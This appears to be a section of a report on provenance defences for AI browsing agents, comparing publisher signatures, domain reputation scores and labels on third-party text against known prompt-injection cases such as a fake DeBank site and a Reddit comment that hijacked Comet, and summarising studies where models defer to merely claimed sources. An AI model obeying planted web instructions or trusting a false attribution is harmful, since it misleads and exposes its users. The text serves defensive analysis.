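In *AI Agent Traps*, Franklin and colleagues suggest web standards that would let sites declare which content they intend for AI systems, and protocols to verify it. They also suggest scoring domains by their history of hosting malicious content and requiring agents to cite sources that users can check. The paper outlines these research proposals only briefly and doesn't specify a technical format or name an organisation to run the scores.

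Websites can already address AI systems through llms.txt files and special headers, but neither proves who wrote the text. A standard way for sites to declare their official guidance for agents would let an agent treat undeclared instructions with more suspicion. A dishonest site owner could still declare planted text as official guidance.

Domain scores would help against known malicious sites but, like blocklists, would miss newly registered ones. An agent that distrusts every new domain would also reject legitimate new sites. On a large forum, one score would cover millions of comments by different people.

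A reliable publisher isn't equally reliable on every subject. A council may be an excellent source on its own bin charges but a poor one on medicine. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that Learn2Discern identifies this variation as a limit of rating whole sources. Learn2Discern is a benchmark that attributes altered answers to real news sites with outside reliability ratings.

Models may also struggle to judge sites of medium credibility. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested agents on an artificial internet in which each site had a credibility score. In pilot runs, models had trouble distinguishing medium-credibility sites from the others, so the researchers left them out of the main experiment. Published scores could help with such sites if they were accurate.

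### Identifying the agent to the site

Web Bot Auth uses signatures for the reverse purpose, to prove an agent's identity to a website. Site operators now recognise agents mainly by the name in their requests, which anyone can copy, or by their network addresses, which are hard to tie to a particular company on shared cloud services. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, formed a working group to find a better method. *WG Action*, the announcement of the group, lists protection against impersonation as one of the reasons.

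*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a proposed method in which the agent's operator signs each request and includes the web address where it publishes its public key. The website fetches the key and verifies the signature. In the simplest form of the method, anyone who captures a signature can reuse it on the same site until it expires, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

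This could expose bots that use an AI agent's name as cover, such as those Cequence found. But a valid signature shows only that someone with a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major's text is not yet a finished standard. The IETF's records list it as an active working-group draft, last updated on 1 September 2026.

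Web Bot Auth gives an agent no information about the pages it reads. It could even help an attacker who uses cloaking, since the server would know exactly which agent had arrived. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that lets websites separate wanted from unwanted bots without tying each request to a particular sender, which would give a cloaking server less information.

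### Provenance against known attacks

Signatures and labels stop different attacks, as four cases from earlier research show.

| Attack | Proof of the publisher's identity | Labels on outsiders' text |
|---|---|---|
| False DeBank site | Helps if the agent knows DeBank's real domain | No help |
| $3 licence scam | Little help | No help |
| Instruction from a site's own operator | No help | No help |
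| Reddit comment that hijacked Comet | No help | Helps if software withholds the comment |

Software that required a signature from debank.com would have caught the fake DeBank site's claim about its publisher. But the scammer could have dropped the claim and validly signed the page with a key for the fake domain, so the agent would still need to know which domain belongs to DeBank. No model in Zscaler's test trusted the fake site when it also had the genuine one.

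The licence scam is harder to detect because its Python library was invented, so there was no genuine publisher to compare it with. An agent could refuse any package from an unfamiliar publisher, but would then reject many useful ones.

Neither method stops site operators from planting instructions, and operators planted most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. The operator's signature would be valid, and the labels depend on the operator's honesty. A signature would leave lasting evidence of who published the text, but the operator could avoid this by leaving the page unsigned.

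Only a minority of those instructions came from outsiders, and labels could have stopped only those. Labels matter more than this share suggests, because several of the most damaging demonstrations, including those against Comet and Atlas, began with outsiders' comments on genuine sites.

### Whether models use source information correctly

No experiment with signed web pages seems to have been published, so it isn't known whether agents would use the signatures correctly. The closest evidence comes from tests in which models received information about a source as ordinary text.

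*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes a small pilot with one small model. Given records with source labels and a rule about which sources had authority, the model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly. When the researchers added five contradictory summaries with their own labels, the score fell to 32, no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. When software removed the summaries before the model saw them, the score stayed at 45.

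The pilot supports having code act on a label instead of leaving the decision to the model, but it is weak evidence about models in general. In 19 of 32 cases, the model changed its judgement when the researchers swapped only the letters of the two answers. The pilot also included no attempts to forge the labels.

In more than ten million trials with 12 models, Kawada and Kellis found that information about the source of an outside answer changed how far a model moved towards that answer. Models can give extra weight to a source that is merely claimed, so an attacker may be able to influence them with a false attribution, without forging a signature.

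Kawada and Kellis also found that models often adopted answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. In one set of logic problems, this happened 93% to 100% of the time. If models handle web pages the same way, a model could recognise that a page had failed its signature check and still use it. Ordinary code can prevent this by withholding the page from the model.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models have strong and sometimes irrational preferences for certain sources, and warns that organisations may need protection against brand impersonation. A verified name would make impersonation harder but would not change the models' preferences.

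### Who decides which sources count

If agents favour signed pages, honest sites without signatures will lose visitors. A large shop can pay to have its pages signed, but a parish council or a hobbyist may not know they need to. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their defence with a list of trusted domains and relying on weaker protections elsewhere. They cite an estimate that 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic. A list of those domains would protect many visits but cover only about one in 8,000 of the 24.8 million hosts in the Common Crawl sample.

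Whoever keeps the list gains power over the sites left off it. The keeper could be a browser company that also sells advertising or runs its own shop. Relying on independent ratings doesn't remove the problem, because those can be disputed too. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares models' assessments of news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and acknowledges that those ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It also warns that someone could exploit how a model responds to a source's identity to make false content look credible or to suppress genuine content.

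Mail providers can already verify a sender's domain through systems such as DKIM, which attaches the domain's signature to a message. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), these systems greatly reduced some kinds of abuse but didn't end spam or phishing. A scammer can send properly signed email from their own domain, just as the operator of a scam page could sign that page.

A genuine publisher can sign false content. If a council employee mistypes a price on a page, or an intruder changes it before the server signs the page, the signature is still valid.

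Checking provenance is most useful where the list of genuine publishers is short and a mistake is expensive, as with banks and payment pages. An agent's software could require a known domain or key before it enters a password or sends money. If the check failed, it could ask the user how to proceed. Applying the same rule to everything an agent reads would block most of the web, including many of the small sites that people send agents to search.
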